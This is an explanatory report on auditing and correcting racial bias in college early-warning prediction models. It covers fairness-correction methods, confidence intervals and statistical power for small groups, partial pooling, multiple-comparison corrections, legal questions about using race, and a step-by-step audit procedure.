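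The disparate impact remover changes students' features to make it impossible to tell from them which category a student belongs to. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) introduced it in response to an American employment guideline, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate can be evidence of discrimination. For each feature, the method ranks students within their own category and gives students with the same rank the same new value. If the median grade average is 3.4 in one category and 3.0 in the other, both medians become 3.2. A partial version moves the values only some of the way to keep more of the original information. However, the method preserves the ranking within each category, so if Hispanic students have higher grades than Black students in the same category, they will still have higher grades afterwards.

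*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) introduced exponentiated gradient reduction, which builds the fairness requirement into training. The user chooses a fairness measure and the largest violation to allow. The algorithm trains a model, measures the violations, increases the penalty for the largest one and trains another model. Training might then penalize a false negative more heavily in the unprivileged category than in the privileged one. The algorithm repeats these steps until the violations are small enough. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to more than two outcomes, which could include dropping out, staying enrolled and graduating.

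The method produces a collection of models, and the software picks one at random for each prediction, so two students with identical records can receive different predictions. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on correction methods, describes a closely related version that guarantees the difference between two groups will be at most twice the allowed violation, so a limit of 2 points would allow a gap of 4. If the two groups are merged categories, the guarantee does not limit the gap between Black and Hispanic students within one of them.

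The meta-fair classifier works with a wider range of fairness measures. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) describes how the algorithm turns the chosen measure into a mathematical constraint and looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Gándara and colleagues describe the classifier as a second model that learns to correct the first model's predictions.

### What the corrections did for each group

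After applying each method to the merged categories, Gándara and colleagues checked the separate groups as well. With the random forest, they found:

| Method | Gap between the merged categories | Results for the separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Disparate impact remover | Slightly smaller | Less bias against every unprivileged group, especially Black students, but no statistical parity |
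| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Reduced the most, but still present | Less bias against Black and Hispanic students on all four measures, with more improvement for Hispanic graduates |
| Meta-fair classifier | Partly reduced | Smaller gaps in error rates for Black and Hispanic students, but no improvement in statistical parity |

Gándara and colleagues conclude from the reweighting result that a shortage of successful unprivileged students in the training data is not a key source of the bias. But they used one set of weights for the whole category, and separate weights for each group would have given successful Black students more influence. Reweighting also worked better with logistic regression and the support vector machine than with the random forest, so the result depends partly on the model.

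The disparate impact remover helped Black students more than the merged comparison suggested, so an auditor who saw only the merged figures might have rejected a method that helped one of its target groups. The remover also reduced White students' advantage more than Asian students' advantage, a difference that the merged privileged category hides.

Exponentiated gradient reduction corrected more of the false negatives among Hispanic students than among Black students. Group size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the survey had slightly more Black than Hispanic students at four-year colleges. Hispanic students had a higher graduation rate, so changing a prediction from failure to success may have been correct more often for them. They also started with a slightly higher false negative rate, so part of their extra improvement may have closed that gap. Chance could also have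 contributed, because each test included few students from either group.

The meta-fair classifier raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the other methods lowered it by 1 or 2. A fairness constraint normally reduces accuracy or leaves it unchanged, so the constraint alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The method may have trained a better classifier of its own. Its results on two of the measures also varied more between random splits. A college should reproduce the improvement on its own data before relying on it.

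These tests also don't show whether a correction would work for later students, because each one randomly split students from the same survey. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared random splits with a test on a later year, using models that predict crime rates in districts of Bristol. With random splits, six results met their standard for an effective correction, an improvement in fairness of more than 25%. Only three did when the models were trained on data from 2016–2021 and tested on 2022. In the later-year test, reweighting increased the random forest's difference in average error between districts with high and low shares of Chinese residents from 14.5 to 20.3 crimes per 1,000 people. A college applies its model to later students, so it should test corrections on a later year too.

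### Correcting many groups at once

A correction for each racial group would still miss some disparities. In fairness gerrymandering, for example, a model looks fair by race and by gender but not to Black women. Kearns and colleagues therefore set a limit for every group that a chosen type of rule can define, such as every combination of race, gender and age band. For false negatives, the requirement is:

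group's share × difference from the overall false negative rate ≤ limit

The share is the percentage of all students who both belong to the group and succeed. If the limit is 0.5%, a group with a 10% share can differ from the overall false negative rate by up to 5 points, and a group with a 2% share by up to 25 points. A group with a share of 0.5% or less can have any rate. Kearns and colleagues allow this deliberately, because nobody can estimate the rates of very small groups reliably.

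Their procedure alternates between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner trains a model that makes as few errors as possible. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest product of share and difference. It doesn't need to list every group, which would be impractical with many characteristics. The Learner then trains a new model with a penalty for unfairness to that group, and the Auditor checks the average of all the models so far. They repeat this until no group exceeds the limit. As with exponentiated gradient reduction, the result is a random mixture of models.

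If both programs always find the best answer, the mixture is almost as accurate as the best mixture that meets the limit, and no group exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. But in practice, the Auditor may miss the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast program can always find that group, so their software approximates the search with linear regression.

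The amount of data needed depends on the number of characteristics rather than the number of groups. Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many students. The product in the formula is smaller for smaller groups, so detecting the same difference in a group a tenth as large could take 100 times as many students in total. These are worst-case figures, and the actual number needed is often lower.

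Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the procedure on four datasets, two of them about students. They limited differences in false positive rates and compared the procedure with a simpler one that corrects for each characteristic separately. Among 396 school pupils, the Learner and Auditor removed all the unfairness they could detect and raised the error rate by 2%. The simpler correction raised it by more than 3% and left a product of 0.002, equivalent to a 2-point difference for a group with a 10% share. Among 2,053 law students, whose protected characteristics included race, income, age and gender, the simpler correction worked almost as well.

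The researchers measured these results on the same records they used for training. With only 396 pupils, a model can fit the groups in the sample closely and still produce unequal results for next year's pupils. The protected characteristics also didn't include race, so the result doesn't show whether the procedure would help Black and Hispanic students equally.

In the dataset on crime in American communities, Kearns and colleagues also checked the Auditor's work with an exhaustive search of 400 groups. After 1,301 rounds, the largest product had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. But in the early rounds, the disparity switched from mostly White communities to mostly Black ones and back again. Stopping the procedure after a few rounds might only have moved the errors from one group to another.

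### Correcting the probabilities instead

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct predicted probabilities rather than error rates. Their goal is multicalibration, which means that predicted probabilities are accurate in every sufficiently large group. Their procedure starts with a 50% chance for everyone or with an existing model's predictions. It then divides each group into bands of similar predictions and compares each band's average prediction with its actual success rate. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the band by the difference.

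In the earlier example, the 250 Black students had a predicted 70% chance of graduating, but only 58% graduated, so the procedure lowers their predictions by 12 points. Some of these students also study part-time, so the change may make predictions for part-time students less accurate. The procedure then checks every group again and stops only when no band needs another change. It must eventually stop because each change brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall. For the same reason, an existing model loses almost no accuracy when corrected and can become more accurate.

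Adding more groups requires relatively little extra data. By the paper's formula, going from ten groups to 100 roughly doubles the number of students needed. Halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples that number, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. A college would probably have to exclude its smallest groups. If each group had to include at least 5% of students, a college of 10,000 would leave out a group of 100 Native American students. Even in larger groups, the procedure skips bands that contain too few students.

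Multicalibration doesn't make false negative rates equal, so a college that wants equal opportunity needs a different correction, or an additional one.

### What newer methods add

Recent methods search for unfair groups more reliably but have not solved the problem of small groups. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) replace the approximate Auditor with a solver that can find the worst-treated group exactly, though the search may take a long time. If that group's disparity exceeds the limit, the solver adds a constraint for the group and looks for a better model, and fewer than ten constraints are often enough. The method describes groups as simple combinations of traits, such as Black women over 25, which would help a college decide whom to support. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that some groups have too little data for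 a reliable check.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses one penalty for all the groups, based on mutual information. This measures how much knowing a person's group helps to guess the model's prediction, and it is zero if knowing the group doesn't help at all. The model learns from small batches of records, and each batch needs members of every group, which is difficult if a group has only 12 students. The formula also weights groups by size, so even a large disparity for a very small group adds little to the penalty. The method can handle many groups, but in their test on income data, Monnier and colleagues classified people only as White or non-White.

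### Can equal error rates leave students worse off?

Error rates can become equal because a model gets worse for the group that had the lowest rate. In the first example, the college could have closed the gap by raising the comparison group's false negative rate from 13% to 21%, which would have helped no student in the combined category. The bias-score correction in Ontario likewise narrowed a gap between men and women in a way that hurt struggling students of both sexes.

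Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that equal error rates can be unfair even without this problem. In their example, the strongest students in one group apply to engineering, while the strongest in another apply to business. Forcing equal rates within each programme would be unfair to qualified applicants from both groups. Multicalibration avoids this by aiming for accurate probabilities.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also discuss a reply to this argument. If past discrimination has lowered a group's results, accurate predictions can perpetuate the disadvantage, and a college may deliberately favour that group to counteract it. They call this "corrective discrimination" and consider it important in many settings.

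A college can also guard against making predictions worse by comparing each group's errors before and after a correction, and rejecting the correction if the more harmful error becomes more common in any group. In Gándara and colleagues' experiment, for example, the meta-fair classifier considerably reduced the false positive rate for White students. In an early-warning system, this would help struggling White students because advisers would contact more of them. Closing the same gap by raising the false positive rates for Black and Hispanic students would leave more struggling students without help.

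### Could using race in a correction be unlawful?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups for special treatment can be illegal in some contexts. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, so a college that adjusts admission predictions by race would take a serious legal risk. Because the ruling was about admissions, it doesn't settle whether a college may correct an early-warning system in the same way.

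The legal risk may also depend on when a method uses race. Separate thresholds and the disparate impact remover require a student's group to make a prediction. With reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction, a college can use race in training and leave it out of the finished model. A college could argue that such a model doesn't treat any student differently because of race, but a court might still object that the college designed it to change the results for particular racial groups.

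Multicalibration can avoid using race by defining groups with other features, such as part-time enrollment or distance from campus. But if none of the features used distinguishes Black students from others, the correction may leave the errors for Black students unchanged.

Counting errors by race doesn't change anyone's prediction, so a college can do it even if its lawyers advise against every correction. The college can then see which groups its model predicts poorly, and collect better data or stop using the model where its errors do the most harm.

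## How can an audit examine small groups without mistaking chance for bias?

An audit that separates the groups will include some small ones, and a small group's error rate depends heavily on which students happened to enrol that year. Sampling error, the difference between the rate in a sample and the underlying rate, can make a fair model look biased or a biased one look fair. Auditors can gather more data, use information from other groups or ask the students, but each remedy depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

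### How far chance can move a rate

Suppose a model's underlying false negative rate for a group is 20%. Among 50 successful students, the observed rate will fall within about 11 percentage points of 20% in 95% of samples, so an audit could easily find 10% or 30%. Among 1,000 successful students, the margin is about 2.5 points.

Chance can also hide a real gap. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To tell a false negative rate of 12% from one of 20% with that power, an auditor needs roughly 325 successful students in each group. With 50 in each, the test would detect the gap only about one time in five. If the comparison group has thousands of successful students, the smaller group needs only 150 to 200, depending on the test.

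The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is that at least one will look unusual by chance. If eight groups of 50 successful students all have a true error rate of 20%, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 16 percentage points on average. A dean who saw 12% for one group and 28% for another would probably suspect a problem with the model, but chance alone could produce that gap.

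Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated models that treat everyone alike. In one simulation, 30% of 1,000 students succeeded, and the model had a 10% chance of misclassifying each student, regardless of group. Across all but the most extreme tenth of runs, the false positive rate for a group of ten students ranged from 11.5 percentage points below everyone else's to 18.8 points above it.

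The AUC was even less stable. In a group of ten where one in ten succeeds, only one student succeeds, so the AUC depends on where the model ranks that student. When the model's true AUC was 0.9 for everyone, the small group's measured AUC ranged from 0.34 below the others' to 0.12 above. Choi and colleagues started at ten because some researchers use it as the minimum group size for an audit, but that minimum now looks far too low.

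A group's size also limits the rates it can have. If a group has five graduates, its false negative rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so it can't match a comparison group's 12% however fair the model is. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that such restrictions distort comparisons between groups of very different sizes. It analyses fifteen measures, including accuracy, and finds that small samples can make them unstable or misleading.

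### An interval beside every rate

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook formula is unreliable for small groups. If a model makes no errors among ten graduates, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true error rate must be zero. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives 0% to 28%.

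Choi and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the gap between two groups' rates with Newcombe's method, which combines the groups' Wilson intervals. The table shows the results for the invented college whose combined category hid two disparities. The comparison group has 1,000 graduates and a false negative rate of 12%.

| | Graduates | False negatives | Rate | Gap to comparison group | 95% interval for the gap |
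|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 800 | 80 | 10% | −2 points | −5 to +1 |
| Black | 150 | 30 | 20% | +8 points | +2 to +15 |
| Native American | 50 | 14 | 28% | +16 points | +5 to +30 |
| Combined category | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% | +0.4 points | −2 to +3 |
| Pacific Islander | 6 | 1 | 17% | +5 points | −9 to +44 |

(The Pacific Islander row is new, and the combined category leaves these students out.)

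The combined category has a narrow interval around a gap of almost zero. The estimate is precise, but the average it measures fits none of the three groups, so collecting more data on the combined category would not have exposed the problem. The Black and Native American intervals are wide, but neither includes zero, so a group of 50 can be large enough to reveal a disparity if the disparity is large.

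In a significance test, the gaps for Hispanic and Pacific Islander students would both be "not significant". But the data rule out a gap of more than about 5 points for Hispanic students and rule out very little for Pacific Islander students. Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because readers so often take "not significant" to mean "fair".

They doubt that any useful educational algorithm is entirely free of bias, so they would also like researchers to estimate how biased a model is rather than declare it biased or unbiased. That suits research, but a college still has to decide whether to keep its model. To do so, it can choose in advance the smallest gap that would make it act. If it chooses 5 points, the gap exceeds the limit for Native American students but not for Hispanic students. The gap for Black students may or may not exceed it. For Pacific Islander students, nobody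 can tell. Ruling out a 5-point gap for them would take nearly 200 graduates, even if their observed rate exactly matched the comparison group's.

The AUC is not a simple proportion, so Newcombe's method doesn't apply. Choi and colleagues instead use bootstrapping, which measures how much the AUC gap varies across thousands of resamples. They tried both methods on a public dataset of 3,630 college students. The false positive rate was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men. Even with roughly 210 non-graduates of each sex in the test set, the interval for that gap ran from −2.8 to 15.3 points. The interval for the AUC gap also included zero.

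Some researchers suggest bootstrapping, which resamples the existing data, when a college can't collect more, partly because collecting more from marginalised students can mean more surveillance. But resampling doesn't add information. If a model makes no errors among ten graduates, every resample of those ten will also contain no errors.

All these intervals are calculated as if the students in the audit were a random sample of those the model will score. They reflect uncertainty from chance, but not from faulty records or a change in admissions.

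### A measure that chance inflates

Many education researchers summarise the gap between two groups with ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019. An ROC curve shows what happens as an analyst lowers the threshold for predicting success. It plots the share of successful students predicted to succeed against the share of unsuccessful students predicted to succeed. The AUC is the area under one such curve, and ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

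ABROCA = total area of |group 1's curve − group 2's curve|

The vertical bars make every difference positive. Suppose a model ranks Black students better at strict thresholds and White students better at lenient ones. The curves cross, and the two AUCs may be equal because the differences cancel out. ABROCA adds up the sizes of the differences, so it is still above zero.

Random differences between two groups' curves can't cancel out either, so ABROCA is almost always above zero in a sample, even for a perfectly fair model. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups for which the model had the same true curve, with an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. It was higher when 90% of the students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, and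 highest when both were true. An audit of a dropout model for Native American students would usually have both imbalances.

An auditor therefore needs to know how large an ABROCA chance alone would produce. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that none of the standard distributions he tried describes these chance values well, and proposed a randomisation test. The auditor calculates ABROCA, shuffles the group labels among the students at random, calculates it again, and repeats this many times. If only 2% of the shuffled results exceed the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Where graduation rates differ between groups, it would be sensible to shuffle the labels separately for graduates and non-graduates, so that each group keeps its own rate.

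The test prevents many false alarms but needs a lot of data. With 1,000 students in the test set, split equally between two groups, it reached 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 students. When one group made up 90% of a test set of 2,000, power was low even for a difference of 0.1. Borchers notes that test sets in higher-education research rarely exceed 2,000 students, so some published findings of fairness may only reflect small samples.

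ABROCA also covers thresholds that no adviser would use. If a college contacts everyone below one fixed threshold, the error rates at that threshold matter more.

### Pooling years and campuses

Borchers suggests combining data from several sites. A college with ten Native American graduates a year would need 15 to 20 years to collect records on 150 to 200 of them. Six similar campuses would have records on 180 after three years.

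Pooling records across years and campuses assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate in every year and at every campus. If the college retrained its model last year, the old version's errors are weak evidence about the new one. The college can instead run the new version on older records, as long as it leaves out those used for training. The auditor should also look at each campus separately, because a pooled rate can hide a disparity at one of them, though the separate rates will be noisier.

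Researchers can often audit more students from a small group without collecting new data. They usually test a model on about 20% of their records, which leaves only about ten students from a group of 50. With five-fold cross-validation, they train the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the students each time. Every student then gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on their record, so all 50 can count in the audit. Borchers cautions that researchers still need to study how reliable bias measures are under this procedure. Small test sets are hardly a problem in a working early-warning system, because every new student the model scores is a test case.

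### Borrowing information from other groups

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups' error rates together. It assumes that the true rates are scattered around a common mean, and it uses the data to estimate both the mean and the amount of scatter. It then moves each group's observed rate towards the mean, furthest for the groups with the least data. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between estimating each group alone and merging them all:

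estimate = common mean + weight × (observed rate − common mean)

weight = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose a college has eight groups, with an estimated mean false negative rate of 16% and a standard deviation between groups of 5 points (a variance of 25). In one group, the model made 14 false negatives among 50 graduates, a rate of 28%. The sampling variance for 50 graduates is about 27, so the weight on the group's own rate is 25 ÷ (25 + 27), or 0.48. The estimate is 16 + 0.48 × (28 − 16), or about 22%. With 800 graduates and the same observed rate, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate about 27%.

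If the groups are similar, estimates from partial pooling are closer to the truth on average than the raw rates. The highest observed rate is usually partly inflated by chance, and partial pooling adjusts for that.

Partial pooling can also hide a real difference. If the group's true rate is 28%, the estimate will still average only about 22%. For a group with ten graduates and a true rate of 40%, the estimate would average about 20%. Partial pooling changes the smallest groups' rates the most, and those are the groups the auditor separated the data to examine. Like the combined category, it averages their rates with those of other groups, but to a lesser degree.

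The formula assumes that the auditor has no prior reason to expect one group to differ from the others. That would be a poor assumption for Native American students if many of them attended schools whose transcripts the predictive model handles poorly. An auditor who suspects this can account for it in the adjustment, and should in any case report the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates. With only three or four groups, the estimate of how much the groups vary will also be unreliable.

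Other ways of smoothing small groups' rates have the same weakness. The measure from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* uses a prior assumption to steady the estimates for small groups, and Němeček and colleagues point out that the strength of that assumption determines the result when there are many protected characteristics. Briscoe and colleagues offer another smoothing method, Cross Prior Smoothing, but an auditor would need to check whether real gaps still appear after smoothing.

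Structured regression estimates a subgroup's rate from the characteristics that define it. In a simple version, the false negative rate might be 12% for full-time White students, with 8 percentage points added for Native American students and 6 for part-time students. The estimate for part-time Native American students is then 26%. It can be made even if there are only nine such students, because most of the information comes from other students. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* reports that, in tests on two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, this method gave much more accurate estimates than calculating each subgroup's rate separately, especially for small subgroups.

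The simple version of the regression assumes that the effects of different characteristics add up. In Kearns and colleagues' example of fairness gerrymandering, the model gives a positive prediction to every Black man and white woman and no one else. The regression would estimate a 50% chance of a positive prediction for all four groups and miss the disparity. An auditor can add a term for each combination of characteristics, but the estimate for the nine students would again depend mainly on those nine. Tests of how well the regression fits can show that the assumption is wrong, but they too have little power when the misfit affects only a few students.

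### Allowing for many comparisons

An auditor who tests one group at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is fair. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used on their hospital data, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the eight groups needs a p-value below 0.00625. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. Detecting the difference between 12% and 20% would take about 530 successful students per group instead of 325.

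The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 5% ÷ 8, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the eight p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03, 0.20, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85, Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

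The choice between the stricter and the less strict method should depend on what a college will do when a group is flagged. If someone will only read student files, missing a real problem is worse than spending an afternoon on a false alarm, so the less strict method makes sense. A college that would cancel a vendor's contract over one flagged group may want the stricter method.

Intervals should also be adjusted for the number of groups. In the table above, adjusting for four separate groups would lower the bottom of the Native American interval from 5 points to 3 and the bottom of the Black interval from 2 points to just under 1, so both would still exclude zero.

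Neither correction works if the auditor counts the wrong number of tests. Someone who tries five ways of merging the groups and reports only the most striking result has made many more comparisons than the report shows. A college that would rather not find bias could add pointless groups, since every extra test makes the threshold stricter.

### Asking the students

Ten graduates are too few to give a useful estimate of an error rate, but an auditor can read ten files and talk to ten people. Suppose the model wrongly predicted failure for two of them. Both say in interviews that they transferred credits from a tribal college, and their files show that the admissions office never entered the credits. The college can correct the records without knowing whether the group's actual false negative rate is 10% or 40%.

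Interviews can reveal how an error arose, but not how common it is. The auditor should also speak to students whose results the model predicted correctly. If they had missing credits too, those may not explain the errors. Students also have to trust the interviewer. Choi and colleagues note that past exploitation by researchers has left many marginalised communities wary of institutions. It is also hard to promise anonymity in a group of ten.

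### Would a different model or grouping give a different answer?

Even with enough students, a result may depend on choices that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) built a version of one model for every possible combination of 11 such choices. The model used about 100,000 records covering 15 years to predict whether first-year students at a large US public university would return the following autumn.

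| Who decides | Decisions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Whether to include transfer students, students from the pandemic period, sex, and race | 16 |
| Data scientists | How to handle missing values, how much data to train on, how to code categories, whether to rescale the data, and how to balance the outcomes | 48 |
| Machine-learning engineers | Which of three types of model to use, and which of three settings | 9 |

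Multiplying the three gives 6,912 versions. Including race hardly changed the AUC, but leaving it out lowered the racial gap in equalized odds by about 0.1 in some versions. How the data scientists balanced the outcomes mattered more. About 98% of students returned, and one method balanced the outcomes by discarding most of the returning students from the training data. This lowered the racial gap by 0.3 to 0.6 in most versions. It also lowered the AUC by 0.2 to 0.25, and Tang and colleagues think the gap shrank because the model had become bad at predicting for every race.

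Testing thousands of versions doesn't solve the problem of small groups. A test set of 20,000 records would contain only about 400 students who left. If a racial group made up 1% of students, its false positive rate would depend on about four of those 400. Since every version draws on the same records, a chance pattern among those four students could reappear in thousands of results.

Tang and colleagues varied whether the model used race but not how they grouped it. They could have varied the grouping in both training and the audit. In training, each model could receive no racial information, a single label for underrepresented students, the federal categories, or detailed origins. Four options instead of two would double the number of models to 13,824. In the audit, they could check each model under several groupings without retraining it, and four groupings would give 55,296 results.

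An auditor could then test each version of the model twice, once with a combined category and once with separate groups, and count how many versions pass the first test but fail the second. If most did, the problem would not depend on one analyst's choices. Finer groupings produce larger gaps by chance, so the auditor would have to account for this, perhaps by shuffling the group labels under each grouping to estimate the gap expected from chance alone.

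### Using race to check a model rather than to predict

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, argue that colleges and schools should generally leave race and similar characteristics out of their models and use them to check the predictions instead. They find mixed evidence that including these characteristics improves accuracy, and they see several ways it can do harm.

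A model that uses race as a predictor may rely less on information an adviser could act on. If absence and race both predict dropout, the model may give race some of the weight that absence would otherwise have had. An adviser can help a student attend more often but can't change the student's race. If the college has improved a group's prospects since the model was trained, that group's risk scores will also stay too high.

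A model may also learn instructors' bias from the grades they give. In a 2013 study by Wolff and colleagues, adding a demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. The researchers later told a conference audience that the variable was race. Students from a disadvantaged group had received lower course grades than others with the same assignment marks and participation. Baker and colleagues think the model learned the instructors' bias, and doubt that telling those instructors the students are "at risk" would help.

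Broad labels also cause problems for students who differ from the rest of their group. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black speak a language other than English at home. Predictions can also get worse for groups without a label. For example, if schools punish both Black and Native American students too harshly, but the data contain too few Native American students for a racial label and enough Black students for one, the model may use the label in place of disciplinary records. This makes the predictions slightly better for Black students and worse for Native American students.

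Yu and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that leaving race out can amount to "colour-blindness", which ignores the inequalities students face. Baker and colleagues reply that an adviser who sees race listed as a risk factor may blame the student's culture rather than the college. They accept that some models may need race but want developers to justify each case. Their position seems the safer default, but it is not a rule. Adding race had opposite effects on the fairness of Bird and colleagues' two models, so a college has to test its own model with and without race.

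### A procedure for the auditor

1. Record each student's full answer about race, ethnicity and origin, and save the prediction that staff saw.

2. Before looking at any errors, write down the groups, the error rates to compare and the smallest gap that would lead the college to act. Work out how many students it would take to detect that gap.

3. Include every student whose prediction is a fair test of the current model, from several years or campuses if necessary.

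4. For each group, publish the number of students with the relevant outcome, the number of errors, the rate and its interval. Where privacy rules prevent this, check the group internally and list it among those checked.

5. Put the combined figure in the same table as the separate ones, so that nobody can quote it without seeing what it contains.

6. Correct for the number of comparisons planned in step 2. If the audit includes partially pooled estimates, print the raw rates next to them.

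7. Justify every merger. A shortage of Pacific Islander students may be a reason to merge them with another small group, but it is no reason to merge 800 Hispanic students with 150 Black students.

8. Write "no disparity larger than 5 points" only if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. If it includes both zero and gaps large enough to matter, write "too few to tell" instead of "no disparity". The entry for the six Pacific Islander graduates would read "one false negative among six graduates; too few to tell". The college would then interview those students and add the next year's graduates to the count.
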